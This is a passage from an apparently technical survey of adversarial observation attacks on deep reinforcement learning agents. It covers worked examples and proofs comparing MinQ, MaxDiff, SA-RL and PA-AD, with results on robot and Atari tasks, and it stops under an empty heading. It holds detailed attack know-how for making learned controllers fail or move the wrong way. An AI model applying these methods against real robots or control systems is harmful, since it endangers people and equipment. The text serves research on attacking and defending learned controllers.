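Pattanaik and colleagues' results also suggest that an attack's objective can matter more than the method used to optimize it. They tested a crude attack that tries random perturbations and keeps the one that leads to the action with the lowest Q value in the true state. It did more damage than Huang and colleagues' gradient attack on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. Combining the Q-value check with a gradient worked even better.

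### A two-state example

A simplified version of an example by Sun and colleagues shows where the heuristic objectives fail. The victim starts in state s1, where action a1 leads to state s2 without a reward and action a2 ends the episode with a reward of 4. In s2, a1 gives a reward of 10, a2 gives none, and both end the episode. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

The victim picks a1 with probability 0.8 in both states. The attacker can move this probability up or down by at most 0.2 in s1 and 0.5 in s2, though never above 1.

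Without an attack, s2 is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the victim's return from s1 is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2.

In s2 the attacker's best choice is obvious. It lowers the probability of a1 to 0.3, which reduces the value of s2 to 3.

In s1 the victim's Q values are 8 for a1 and 4 for a2. MinBest, MaxWorst and MinQ therefore all lower the probability of a1 to 0.6. The return is then 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4.

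The optimal attacker does the opposite in s1, raising the probability of a1 to 1. The victim then always reaches s2, where it earns 3 on average. It loses more this way because the attacker has much more influence in s2 than in s1.

MinQ wrongly assigns a1 a value of 8. The victim would earn 8 from s2 if nobody interfered there, but the same attacker will reduce that to 3. MinQ calculates future rewards as if the attack stopped after the current step. MinBest makes the same mistake when it treats the victim's preferred action as the one most worth preventing.

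MaxDiff does not depend on value. Sun and colleagues define it with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. In s1, moving from 0.8 to either 0.6 or 1 gives a distance of 0.2, so MaxDiff does not distinguish between the attacker's best and worst choices.

Other measures of distance break the tie, but for reasons unrelated to reward. The KL divergence of the attacked probabilities q from the original ones p is Σ p ln(p/q). It becomes infinite if q gives a probability of 0 to an action that the victim sometimes takes, so an attacker who maximises it raises the probability of a1 to 1 in both states. The victim then earns 10, more than it would without an attack. A softmax policy never reaches a probability of exactly 1, but the problem remains just below 1. In s2, a probability of 0.999 gives a divergence of 0.88, while 0.3 gives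 0.53.

Schott and colleagues describe a 2025 attack for continuous actions that uses the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln Σ √(pq). Maximising that distance happens to produce the optimal attack in this example.

| Attack | Probability of a1 in s1 | Probability of a1 in s2 | Victim's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| MinBest, MaxWorst or MinQ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| MaxDiff, total variation | 0.6 or 1 | 0.3 | 3.4 or 3.0 |
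| MaxDiff, KL divergence | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| MaxDiff, Bhattacharyya | 1 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

### How general the failure is

MinQ picks the wrong direction whenever the reward for ending the episode in s1 lies between 3, the value of s2 under attack, and 8, its value without an attack, not only when the reward is 4. The larger the reward, the further MinQ falls short of the optimal attack. If a2 gave a reward of 7.9, MinQ would leave the victim with 4.96, while the optimal attack would still leave it with 3.

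Sun and colleagues say that an attack has an "optimal formulation" if every exact solution of its objective is an optimal adversary, whatever the environment, victim and budget. They prove in four lemmas that none of the four types meets this standard. The lemma for MinBest is the strongest, because it proves that no solution of MinBest is optimal for some environment and victim. The other three prove only that some solution is not optimal, so a tie is enough to prove them, as with MaxDiff in s1. The two-state example also supports the stronger conclusion for MaxWorst and MinQ, because each has only one solution there and it is not optimal.

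MaxWorst can fail even when only the immediate reward matters. Suppose three actions give rewards of 10, 5 and 0, and the victim picks them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The attacker can raise the probability of the worst action by 0.1 by lowering the probability of either other action by the same amount. The victim's expected reward falls from 6.5 to 5.5 if the attacker lowers the probability of the best action, but only to 6 if it lowers that of the middle one. MaxWorst scores the two options equally, while MinQ picks the first.

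Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument with grid worlds in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one grid, the routes to the reward and the trap share a cell, and both leave that cell by moving right. An attacker who diverts the victim from its preferred action at every step also stops it from moving right in that cell, which keeps it out of the trap.

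Letting the attacker skip some steps does not fully solve this. If the attack only pushes the victim away from its preferred action, the victim's network determines which way the victim moves instead, and that may not be toward the trap.

These results show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are or how much damage a heuristic attacker typically misses. Sun and colleagues' proofs also assume a range of action probabilities for the attacker in each state instead of deriving it from a neural network and a budget ε. In the corridor with two traps, MinQ finds an optimal attack for k = 3, because stepping towards the nearer trap has the lower Q value in every cell even without further interference.

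How much planning matters also depends on the budget. With ε = 1/255, Zhang and colleagues' ten-step PGD attack took an ordinary DQN agent to Pong's minimum score of −21, so no amount of planning could have done better. Sun and colleagues used a budget about twenty times smaller in Pong, and there the heuristic attacks fell short of the minimum:

| Game | No attack | MinBest | MinQ | MaxDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
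| Pong, ε = 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 |
| Road Runner, ε = 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 |

MinBest was the strongest of the three in Pong and MinQ was the strongest in Road Runner, while the learned attack reached the minimum score in both games. MinQ may have done worse than MinBest in Pong because it tries to make the agent take one particular action, which may not be possible with a very small budget, whereas almost any change of action works for MinBest.

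Attacks that plan one step at a time are also less effective against victims with memory. *CIVA* (2026) studies attacks on world-model agents, which learn a model of their environment and combine successive images into a recurrent internal state. This state smooths out isolated pixel noise, so an attacker who optimises each frame separately struggles to build up an effect over a long episode.

### Using values computed under attack

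MinQ needs only one change to become optimal. Using V*, the victim's value under the optimal adversary, define

Q*(s, a) = Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V*(s′)]

This is the victim's expected return if it takes action a now and the optimal attack continues afterwards. The Bellman equation for the optimal adversary then becomes

V*(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Q*(s, a)

The right-hand side is the MinQ objective with Q* in place of Q^π. An attacker who minimises it at each step still chooses one perturbation at a time and can use the same gradient methods, but the attack is now optimal if the minimisation is exact. MinQ's fault is therefore in its value function, not its gradient step. In state s1 of the two-state example, Q* is 3 for a1 and 4 for a2, so the attacker steers the victim towards a1 and leaves it with 3.0.

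Robust Sarsa gives the attacker a more reliable estimate of Q^π, but it does not correct this fault, because Q^π is the victim's expected return when nobody attacks it at later steps. Even a perfect RS network would assign a value of 8 to a1 in s1. Qiaoben and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier targeted attacks, which they say assume that the attacked policy performs about as well as the original one.

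Assuming the worst possible future can also mislead the attacker. Sun and colleagues note that an attacker could define the worst action by the Q values of the worst possible policy. In the example, that policy always picks a2 in s2, which makes s2 worth 0, so the attacker would steer towards s2. This is correct when ending the episode in s1 pays 4. If ending there paid only 2, steering towards s2 would leave the victim with 3, while steering away would leave it with less, 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6. To choose correctly, the attacker needs the value of s2 under an attack that its budget allows.

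One way to find this value is policy iteration, a standard method for solving MDPs. The attacker starts with an adversary that always shows the true state, so the victim's Q function is Q^π. The first round of policy iteration then chooses the most damaging observation in every state according to Q^π, which is exactly what MinQ does. If Q^π is exact, MinQ can't leave the victim better off than it would be without an attack, a guarantee that MaxDiff lacks.

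In the second round, the attacker recomputes the Q function for a victim under the MinQ attack. The value of a1 in s1 falls from 8 to 3, and the most damaging choice in s1 switches to the optimal one. Larger problems may need more rounds. An attacker who does not know the environment's transition rule has to use reinforcement learning in each round, estimating the new values by running the current attack and recording the victim's rewards.

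## Learning the perturbation end to end

An attacker who trains a neural network to output the perturbation itself needs no per-step objective. The only training signal is the victim's lost reward. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2021, using PPO to train both the adversary and the victims. Sun and colleagues named the method SA-RL and described it as "end-to-end" because a single network turns the true observation into a perturbation.

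### The algorithm

The attacker starts with a fixed victim π, a budget ε and an adversary network ν with random weights. The network takes the true state as input and outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution over perturbations. Each time step then runs as follows:

1. The attacker feeds the true state s to the network and samples a perturbation vector Δ, which has one number for each number in s.
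2. The attacker clips every coordinate of Δ to the range from −ε to ε and adds the result to s. This gives the false observation ŝ.
3. The victim acts on ŝ, and the environment returns the reward r and the next state s′.
4. The attacker stores the record (s, Δ, −r, s′).

Once there is a full batch of records, the attacker updates the network with PPO and collects a new batch.

On Hopper, s and Δ each contain 11 numbers and ε is 0.075. If the attacker samples 0.12 for the first coordinate and −0.03 for the second, the victim sees the first raised by 0.075 and the second lowered by 0.03. If the victim then receives a reward of 3.1, the attacker receives −3.1.

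PPO also trains a second network to estimate the attacker's future reward from each state. The advantage A is the difference between what the attacker goes on to receive and this estimate. Suppose the second network predicts that the victim will earn 240 more from s, but the victim earns only 225 after the perturbation Δ. The advantage of Δ is then 15. Let ρ be the probability density of Δ under the updated adversary network, divided by its density under the network that sampled it. PPO adjusts the weights to maximise the average over the batch of

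min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A)

The update makes Δ more likely in s if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The constant c limits the change from one batch. With c = 0.2, raising the probability of a good perturbation by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further.

The network outputs Δ instead of ŝ because the permitted observations all lie close to s. An untrained network that output ŝ directly would usually miss this small region. Clipping would then move most of its samples to the same corner of B(s), and the attacker would learn nothing from comparing them.

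The same problem can still arise with Δ. If the mean for one coordinate drifts to 0.3 while ε is 0.075, clipping turns nearly every sample into 0.075, so the attacker rarely tries other values for that coordinate. PPO can counter this with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the distribution wide.

### What the attacker needs

The PPO objective contains the adversary's own probabilities and the recorded rewards but nothing from inside the victim's network, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's gradients or weights. SA-RL would work the same way against a lookup table or a hand-written controller, neither of which has a gradient to follow.

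The attack needs little new software either. In their published code, *ATLA robust RL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues run it with a program written to train an agent and an adversary together. They set the agent's learning rate to zero, so only the adversary changes.

The attacker does need to practice for a long time with the victim or an exact copy of it. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL for 2 million steps on each of the three smaller robot tasks and for 5 million on Ant. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so 2 million steps is at least 2,000 episodes. Zhang and colleagues had also trained their ordinary victims on the three smaller tasks for 2 million steps, so learning to attack such a victim took as much experience as the victim had needed to learn its task.

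The attacker also has to know the victim's reward at every step. A simulator provides it, but someone attacking a real robot might have to estimate it, for example from the robot's speed. Russo and Proutiere point out that the attacker can instead choose any reward that depends on what it can observe. For instance, to make a control system oscillate, the attacker can take the energy the victim uses as its reward.

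### Results on four robot tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-RL on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and HalfCheetah, with the budgets given earlier. The adversary was a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The victims were PPO agents with no training against attacks. Because PPO results vary between runs, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each task, ranked them by their robustness to simpler attacks and used the median one, so the results do not depend on an unusually fragile victim. During the tests the victim used its mean torques rather than sampling them.

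They compared SA-RL with five other attacks. RS is the version of MinQ with a separately trained Q network, and MAD moves the victim's torques as far as possible. The random attack adds uniform noise within the budget. The critic attack follows the gradient of the victim's own value function. The Snooping attack, like SA-RL, does not use the victim's gradients. It records 100 episodes of the victim's behaviour, trains an imitator on them, runs MAD against the imitator and shows the resulting observations to the victim.

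The table gives the victim's average return over 50 episodes.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| Random | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,261 | 5,486 |
| Critic | 1,464 | 3,424 | 4,934 | 5,761 |
| Snooping | 2,234 | 2,786 | 3,668 | 1,637 |
| MAD | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,759 | 1,836 |
| RS | 794 | 1,336 | 268 | 489 |
| SA-RL | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |

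SA-RL was the strongest attack on all four tasks, and RS came second each time. The gap between them was 158 on Hopper and 250 on Walker2d, where RS had already removed at least 70% of the victim's return. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the gap was more than 1,100.

On Hopper, SA-RL also made the victim fail much more consistently. The standard deviation between episodes was 9, compared with 238 under RS, which suggests that the adversary had found a single method that worked nearly every time.

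### From stalling to running backwards

On both Ant and HalfCheetah, the victim stopped moving under RS and earned a positive return less than a tenth of its usual one. Under SA-RL, it moved in the opposite direction from its goal, and its return became negative.

A likely reason is that running backwards takes a long series of coordinated movements. RS doesn't account for later perturbations, so it gives no credit to one that only prepares for them. PPO trains the adversary on the rewards that follow each perturbation while the attack continues, so it can reinforce a perturbation that does little immediate damage but puts the body in a position from which later ones can drive it backwards.

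The backward movement is slow. HalfCheetah's return of −660 over 1,000 steps averages −0.66 per step, compared with about 7.1 when the victim runs forwards undisturbed. Part of the negative return comes from the task's penalty for large torques.

The direction of movement still matters for judging the risk, because for many machines stopping is a fairly safe way to fail and driving in the wrong direction is not. A designer who tested these victims only with RS might conclude that an attacker could at worst stop the robot.

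An attacker can do less of this kind of damage in Hopper and Walker2d, because the episode ends when the figure falls. The victim then stops earning reward, but it also can't lose any more. HalfCheetah has no such rule, so the attacker can keep lowering the return for all 1,000 steps.

### The strongest of many adversaries

For the SA-RL figures in the table, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries against each victim, varying the learning rate and other PPO settings, and reported the lowest return that any adversary achieved. For RS, they reported the lowest result from 30 different Q networks.

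This is a reasonable way to look for a victim's worst case. Every adversary stays within the budget, so one success is enough to show that the victim can fail that badly. But the result does not indicate how well a single attempt is likely to work. When Sun and colleagues ran their own search on Walker2d, only one of 216 settings brought the victim's return to between 1,000 and 2,000.

The search also multiplies the amount of training needed. If each adversary takes 2 million steps, training 150 of them takes 300 million, or 150 times the victim's training. A designer with a simulator can run that many steps, but an attacker who has to practise on someone else's working system probably can't, even though SA-RL doesn't require access to the victim's network.

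Picking the lowest of many averages can also make an attack look stronger than it is, because some averages are low by chance. On Walker2d, the standard deviation across episodes was 516 under SA-RL, so an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 73. If 150 adversaries were all equally strong, the lowest of their averages would typically be about 190 below the true value. The real bias is probably smaller, since most of the adversaries were much weaker than the best one. Testing the chosen adversary again on new episodes would remove this bias.

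A bias of this size matters on Walker2d, where SA-RL beat RS by only 250 and had at least three times as many attempts. It could not explain the gaps on Ant and HalfCheetah.

### Why "optimal" is in quotation marks

Zhang and colleagues call their method the "optimal" attack, with quotation marks throughout the paper. An exact solution of the attacker's MDP is an optimal adversary, but they explain that a neural network only approximates one. A network of fixed size can't represent every possible adversary. PPO also improves the network in small steps, so it may stop at an adversary that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would do more damage.

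Sun and colleagues found a clear case of this on MountainCar, the task of driving an underpowered car up a hill. The victim loses one point per step until it reaches the top, and the episode lasts at most 200 steps, so the lowest possible score is −200. SA-RL lowered the victim's score to −128. Another learned attack in the same paper lowered it to −199.45 with the same number of training steps, so SA-RL had missed a much stronger adversary.

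Sun and colleagues blame sparse rewards for the attacker's difficulty in MountainCar. The size of the observation was not the obstacle, since it consists of only two numbers. The attacker receives +1 at every step until the car reaches the top, whatever perturbation it tries, so it can tell a good perturbation from a bad one only by how long the episode lasts.

Zhang and colleagues' own results include a possible second case. Against a PPO victim with a recurrent network on Walker2d, RS lowered the return to 1,259 and SA-RL only to 1,523. An optimal adversary could not do worse than RS, but the standard deviations were around 900, so the difference may be due to chance.

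The returns under SA-RL are therefore still only upper bounds on the worst-case return, and SA-RL does not show how far above it they are.

### Why direct learning fails on images

At every step, an SA-RL adversary has to output one number for each number the victim observes: 11 on Hopper, 111 on Ant and 28,224 on an Atari game. In Sun and colleagues' Atari networks, the last hidden layer has 512 units, so connecting it to 28,224 outputs takes about 14.5 million weights, compared with about 9,200 for the 18 possible actions.

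The larger difficulty is exploration. Sun and colleagues observe that SA-RL initially behaves much like a random attacker because its adversary starts with random weights. PPO can then reinforce only perturbations that have already done some damage by chance, which rarely happens with images.

The linear approximation behind FGSM shows why random perturbations are weaker than gradient-based ones. An attacker who knows the gradient can change the victim's output by about ε Σ|gᵢ|. With random signs, most of the coordinates' effects cancel, and the typical change is ε√(Σ gᵢ²). If all n coordinates have gradients of the same size, the first change is √n times the second. This factor is about 3 for Hopper, 11 for Ant and 168 for Atari, so a random perturbation of an Atari frame is about as effective as a gradient-based one 1/168 as large.

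The random attack's results on the robot tasks fit this pattern. Noise cut the victim's return by about a third on Hopper and Walker2d and by 23% on HalfCheetah, but by 7% on Ant, whose observations contain by far the most numbers. The comparison is rough because the budgets differ between tasks.

A DQN victim makes exploration even harder, because most random perturbations leave its action unchanged. The rewards in the attacker's data then don't depend on the perturbations, so the PPO updates are pure noise.

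Even when the reward responds to the perturbation, the attacker has to work out which of the 28,224 changes were responsible. Suppose the attacker's reward were Σ gᵢδᵢ, where the gradients gᵢ are equal in size and the changes δᵢ are random. The attacker could estimate the effect of changing one input by multiplying its change δᵢ by the reward and averaging over many trials. In each trial, the other n − 1 inputs add noise about √n times as large as the effect being measured. Averaging over N trials divides the noise by √N, so it takes about n trials for the noise to shrink to the size of the effect. That is about 11 trials for Hopper and 28,224 for a set of Atari frames, and these trials would cover only one state of the game.

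Sun and colleagues trained an SA-RL adversary against a DQN victim in Pong for 5 million frames, but the victim still scored 20 out of a possible 21.

In 2019, Russo and Proutiere identified the size of the attacker's action space as the main difficulty and suggested replacing the image with a short description of it. In Pong, this description could be the positions of the ball and the two bats, so the attacker would choose a few false positions instead of thousands of pixel values. Sun and colleagues object that finding such a description takes expert knowledge of each task. The attacker must also turn the false positions back into an image. Moving the ball by one pixel changes some pixel values by the full contrast between ball and background, far more than the budget of 0.0002 that Sun and colleagues allowed in Pong.

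SA-RL does better on images when the victim's actions are continuous. In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested it on simulated robots that observe 84×84-pixel colour images (21,168 numbers each). They allowed a budget of 8/255, about 0.03, and trained the adversary for about 4 million steps. The table compares SA-RL with MAD.

| Task | No attack | MAD | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 29 | 272 |
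| Walker Walk | 944 | 150 | 631 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 39 | 326 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 26 | 593 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1 | 332 |

SA-RL lowered the return on every task by 32% to 68%. Almost any perturbation changes the torques at least slightly, so the attacker gets some signal from the start. The budget was also more than 150 times the one in Sun and colleagues' Pong test. A larger budget alone does not seem to be enough, since SA-RL lowered the Pong score of Huang and colleagues' victim only from 21 to 18.

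MAD beat SA-RL on all five of these tasks, though it had lost on all four tasks with short observations. MAD doesn't plan ahead, but its attacker can read the victim's network and compute the effect of every pixel on the victim's output in a single backward pass. SA-RL doesn't use the network even when the attacker has access to it, so it has to estimate these effects by trial and error.

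## Searching over the victim's behaviour instead of its inputs

A false observation matters only through the action probabilities it produces, so two perturbed Atari frames that differ in thousands of pixels do the same damage if the victim's network gives the same probabilities for both. Sun and colleagues therefore treat every observation attack as a replacement of the victim's policy. An adversary ν turns the policy π into a new policy:

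π_ν(a|s) = π(a|ν(s))

Searching over the victim's behaviour splits the attacker's problem in two. The victim's network and the budget determine which action probabilities the attacker can produce, and the environment determines how much reward the victim loses as a result. An SA-RL adversary has to learn both parts by trial and error, while an attacker who can read the network only has to learn the second. That attacker also has far fewer numbers to choose, at most 17 on Atari, because the 18 action probabilities sum to 1.

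Sun and colleagues point out that an attack on actions also replaces the victim's policy, but within different limits. The same search could therefore work for attacks on either observations or actions.

### The reachable policy set

The reachable policy set contains every policy that some permitted adversary can make the victim follow:

{π_ν : ν(s) is in B(s) for every state s}

Sun and colleagues call the set of reachable policies the "Adv-policy-set". It always includes the clean policy π, because the attacker may show the true state, and it never shrinks as ε rises. The attacker chooses the observation separately in each state, so combining any reachable action distribution from each state gives a reachable policy.

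For one state with three actions, the set is a region inside a triangle. Each corner represents a policy that always takes one particular action, and the probability of that action falls from 1 at the corner to 0 on the opposite side. The clean policy is a single point. As the attacker moves the false observation around B(s), the victim's action probabilities trace out a region that contains this point. A larger budget gives a larger region, usually lopsided because the network is more sensitive to some changes than to others. The region may have dents or even holes.

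B(s) is in one piece and includes its own edge. If the network is continuous, it preserves both properties, so the region has them too. Sun and colleagues prove that the whole set of reachable policies is then connected and compact.

### The outermost boundary

Draw a ray from the clean policy through any other point in the region. The last reachable point on that ray belongs to the outermost boundary. Formally, a policy π′ is on the outermost boundary if there is no state s and no θ > 0 for which the distribution

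π′(·|s) + θ[π′(·|s) − π(·|s)]

is also reachable. Sun and colleagues' theorem is that at least one optimal attack lies on this boundary. The attacker can therefore ignore every policy that stops short of what the budget allows in its direction.

The definition's condition should apply only in states where π′ differs from π. In a state that the attacker leaves alone, the bracket is zero and the formula returns π′ for every θ, so the definition, taken literally, would exclude any attack that leaves even one state undisturbed. In the corridor with k = 1, where no permitted reading changes the victim's step, it would exclude every policy.

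The proof relies on a result from *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues, 2019). If a policy changes in only one state, and its action distribution there moves along a straight line, then either no state's value ever rises along the line or none ever falls.

Suppose that an optimal attack gives the victim the distribution w in state s, and that another reachable distribution w′ lies further out on the same ray from the clean distribution u. With the attacked policy fixed in all other states, the victim's values are no higher at w than at u, because w belongs to an optimal attack. By the monotonicity result, the values never rise along the ray, so they are no higher at w′ than at w. The attacker can therefore replace w with the last reachable point on the ray without helping the victim, and can then do the same in every other state. Since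 w was already optimal, the values can't be lower at w′ either, so a point short of the boundary is optimal only if it ties with the last reachable point. The argument holds even if some distributions between w and w′ are unreachable, because the monotonicity result covers all policies.

The monotonicity itself has a fairly simple explanation. Let v be the value of state s. From any other state, the victim collects some reward before it first reaches s, and v, suitably discounted, after that. The value of the other state is therefore c + dv, where d is not negative and neither c nor d depends on the policy in s. Substituting these expressions into the Bellman equation for s gives v = A + Dv, so

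v = A/(1 − D)

Both A and D change linearly along the line, and D is at most γ, so the denominator stays positive. A ratio of two such linear functions never changes direction. The other states' values rise and fall with v.

The change can be far from even, as an example from Dadashi and colleagues shows. In one state, the agent can either wait for no reward or end the episode with a reward of 1. If it ends the episode with probability μ at each step, its value is μ/(1 − γ(1 − μ)). For γ = 0.9:

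| Probability μ of taking the reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0 |

Lowering μ from 1 to 0.5 removes only 9% of the agent's value, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0 removes more than half. An attacker who stopped slightly short of μ = 0 could therefore do less than half of the possible damage.

### Which direction to push

In the two-state chain, let p be the victim's probability of choosing a1 in s1 and q its probability of choosing a1 in s2. The return from s1 is 10pq + 4(1 − p). Once the attacker has lowered q to 0.3, the return becomes 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p. This falls as p rises, so the best value for the attacker is the highest one available, p = 1.

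The theorem alone would not have told the attacker to raise p. It only narrows the choice to the ends of the two ranges, 0.6 or 1 for p and 0.3 or 1 for q:

| | p = 0.6 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| q = 1 | 7.6 | 10 |

The attacker can try every candidate when there are four, but a hundred states with two actions each could have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. With three or more actions, a single state can have infinitely many directions.

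The attacker can't choose the direction in each state separately either. The return changes with p at a rate of 10q − 4, so the better direction in s1 reverses when q passes 0.4. Monotonicity also fails when the policy changes in two states at once. If p and q could rise together from 0 to 1, the return would start at 4, fall to 3.6 when both were 0.2, and then rise to 10.

The MinQ objective gives the best direction when it uses Q*, the victim's Q function under the optimal attack. The sum Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Q*(s, a) is linear in the action probabilities, so points of equal value in the triangle lie on parallel lines. The attacker wants the lowest-valued line that still touches the reachable region. The angle of the lines depends on Q*, which in turn depends on what the attacker can do in later states.

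Sun and colleagues illustrate their theory with an MDP from Dadashi and colleagues that has two states, X and Y, three actions in each, and γ = 0.8. The example shows how the angle can change.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in X | −0.1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of moving from X to Y | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Victim's probability in X | 0.215 | 0.429 | 0.356 |
| Reward in Y | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
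| Chance of moving from Y to X | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Victim's probability in Y | 0.271 | 0.592 | 0.137 |

Action 2 in X has an immediate penalty of 1 but usually takes the victim to Y, where the rewards are better. Without an attack, the value of X is 1.56 and the value of Y is 3.49. The Q values in X are 1.30, 1.48 and 1.81, and action 1, which usually keeps the victim in X, has the lowest.

An attacker with enough influence in Y can lower its value enough to make action 2 the worst action in X. This happens once the difference in value between Y and X falls from 1.93 to below 1.61. If the attacker could force any action in either state, the Q values in X would be −1.41, −1.74 and −1.05. An attacker who relied on the clean values would then push the victim towards the wrong action.

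Maximising the distance between the clean and attacked distributions doesn't give the right direction either. This is true of both MaxDiff and the Bhattacharyya distance, which *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses. An attacker who doesn't know the environment's transition rule has to learn the direction from the returns of earlier attacks.

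### The shape of the attainable values

A policy's values can also be plotted as a point, with one coordinate for each state. Dadashi and colleagues proved that the points for all policies of a finite MDP form a polytope, a shape that may have dents but has flat faces, or straight edges in two dimensions. In Sun and colleagues' example, the clean policy is at (1.56, 3.49), the best policy is at the upper right corner, (3.13, 5.31), and the worst is at the lower left, (−1.74, −0.72).

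Sun and colleagues extend this result to the reachable policy set, whose values they say form a smaller polytope inside the first. To draw both polytopes, they sampled 5 million random policies and 100,000 random perturbations of a DQN agent. The agent observed each state as a list of zeros with a single 1. The budget of 0.8 was very large for such an input, since it allowed the attacker to turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.8), which is closer to (0, 1), the code for the other state.

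The optimal attack is the lower left corner of the smaller shape. This corner has the lowest value in both coordinates because a single adversary is the most damaging from every state. An optimal policy is the upper right corner of the larger shape, and Sun and colleagues conclude from the picture that finding an optimal adversary is as difficult as learning an optimal policy.

The claim that the smaller shape is a polytope requires the reachable region to have straight sides. Wang, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions*, show that the set of all policies gives flat faces because each state contributes one flat surface per action, and mixtures of actions add no new ones. The same reasoning applies to a reachable region with straight sides, because it also has finitely many corners. With two actions, the region is always an interval, so it meets this condition.

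With three or more actions, a neural network will usually produce a region with curved edges. The most damaging distribution can move gradually along an edge as the values of other states change, which makes the boundary of the value set curve too. Sun and colleagues' proof does not account for this because it uses one fixed best distribution and one fixed worst distribution per state, even though the worst action in X depends on what happens in Y in their own example.

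They also state the result for any connected and compact set of policies, which is too broad. In the two-state chain, the policies with p = q form such a set, but s2 is worth 10p and s1 is worth 10p² + 4(1 − p), so the values form part of a parabola, which is not a polytope. These problems do not affect the outermost-boundary theorem, whose proof does not use the polytope.

### Victims that need a separate argument

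Treating the reachable region as connected assumes that the victim's action probabilities change continuously with its observation. This isn't true of a DQN agent that always takes its top-ranked action, because its behaviour jumps when the top two actions swap ranks. Its reachable region contains only corners of the triangle, one for the action it would normally take and one for each other action the attacker can induce. Every change of action goes as far as possible in its direction, so the outermost-boundary theorem doesn't rule out any of them.

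Sun and colleagues handle this case with another MDP, in which the attacker chooses an action for the victim to take. The attacker receives an infinite penalty for choosing an action that no permitted observation can induce. Standard results then guarantee an optimal attack that picks one achievable target action in each state. On Atari, the attacker has at most 18 target actions, and often fewer when the budget is small.

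The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, so they do not cover the robot tasks. Monotonicity applies to the probability of an action, not to the size of a torque. A robot might fall at a moderate torque but stay upright at a lower or higher one. An attacker who always pushed the torque as far as possible would miss that fall, so the search has to include intermediate torques.

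## The director and actor, step by step

Sun and colleagues used this search over behaviour to build an attack, which they named Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD). The director is a neural network that learns which change in the victim's behaviour reduces the victim's reward the most. The actor, which does not learn, is a procedure that uses the victim's network to compute a false observation that produces that change. It is unrelated to the "actor" of actor-critic reinforcement learning, which is a network that outputs actions.

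### One time step

A time step of PA-AD runs as follows:

1. The director reads the true state s and proposes a change, written â.
2. The actor searches B(s) for the observation ŝ = g(â, s) that comes closest to producing this change.
3. The victim draws an action a from π(·|ŝ).
4. The environment returns the reward r and the next state s′.
5. The director stores the record (s, â, −r, s′) and uses it to update its network.

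Suppose that in Pong the ball is heading for the top of the screen and the victim is about to move its bat up. The director proposes the action "down". The actor changes the pixels slightly so that the victim's network ranks "down" first, and the bat moves away from the ball. When the victim loses the point some steps later, its reward is −1 and the director's is +1. The learning algorithm then makes the director more likely to propose "down" in similar frames.

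The record differs from an SA-RL record only in its second entry, which holds the proposal instead of the perturbation. Training the director doesn't require a record of which pixels the actor changed. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the director. Sun and colleagues used PPO on the robot tasks and ACKTR, a relative of A2C, on most of the Atari games.

### The director's decision process

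SA-RL treats the victim as part of the attacker's environment. PA-AD does the same with the actor. When the director proposes â in state s, the next state is s′ with probability

P̂(s′|s, â) = Σₐ π(a|g(â, s)) p(s′|s, a)

and the director's reward is

R̂(s, â) = −Σₐ π(a|g(â, s)) R(s, a)

The states and the discount factor are those of the original task. Sun and colleagues call the result the Policy Adversary MDP. Its formulas are those of the attacker's MDP with g(â, s) in place of ŝ and without the penalty C, which is unnecessary because the actor chooses only from observations in B(s). If no permitted observation can produce the change the director requests, the actor gets as close as it can, and the director learns the value of that request from the reward.

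The actor must follow the same rule throughout training, just as the victim's policy must stay fixed. The actor's search can still start from a random point, because the randomness becomes part of P̂.

The two-state chain shows how the director learns. The attacker can move the victim's probability of a1 to any value from 0.6 to 1 in s1 and from 0.3 to 1 in s2. With two actions, the director can choose only two directions, towards a1 or towards a2, and the actor always moves the probability to the end of the range in that direction.

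An untrained director picks each direction half the time, so s2, which gives the victim 3 or 10, is worth 6.5 on average. In s1, a push towards a1 then leaves the victim with 6.5, while a push towards a2 leaves it with 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.5. The director therefore first favours a2 in both states, which is the MinQ attack, with a return of 3.4. But once the director reliably pushes towards a2 in s2, that state is worth only 3. A push towards a1 in s1 now leaves the victim with 3 instead of 3.4, so the director switches to a1 there, which gives the optimal attack.

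### Victims that take their top-ranked action

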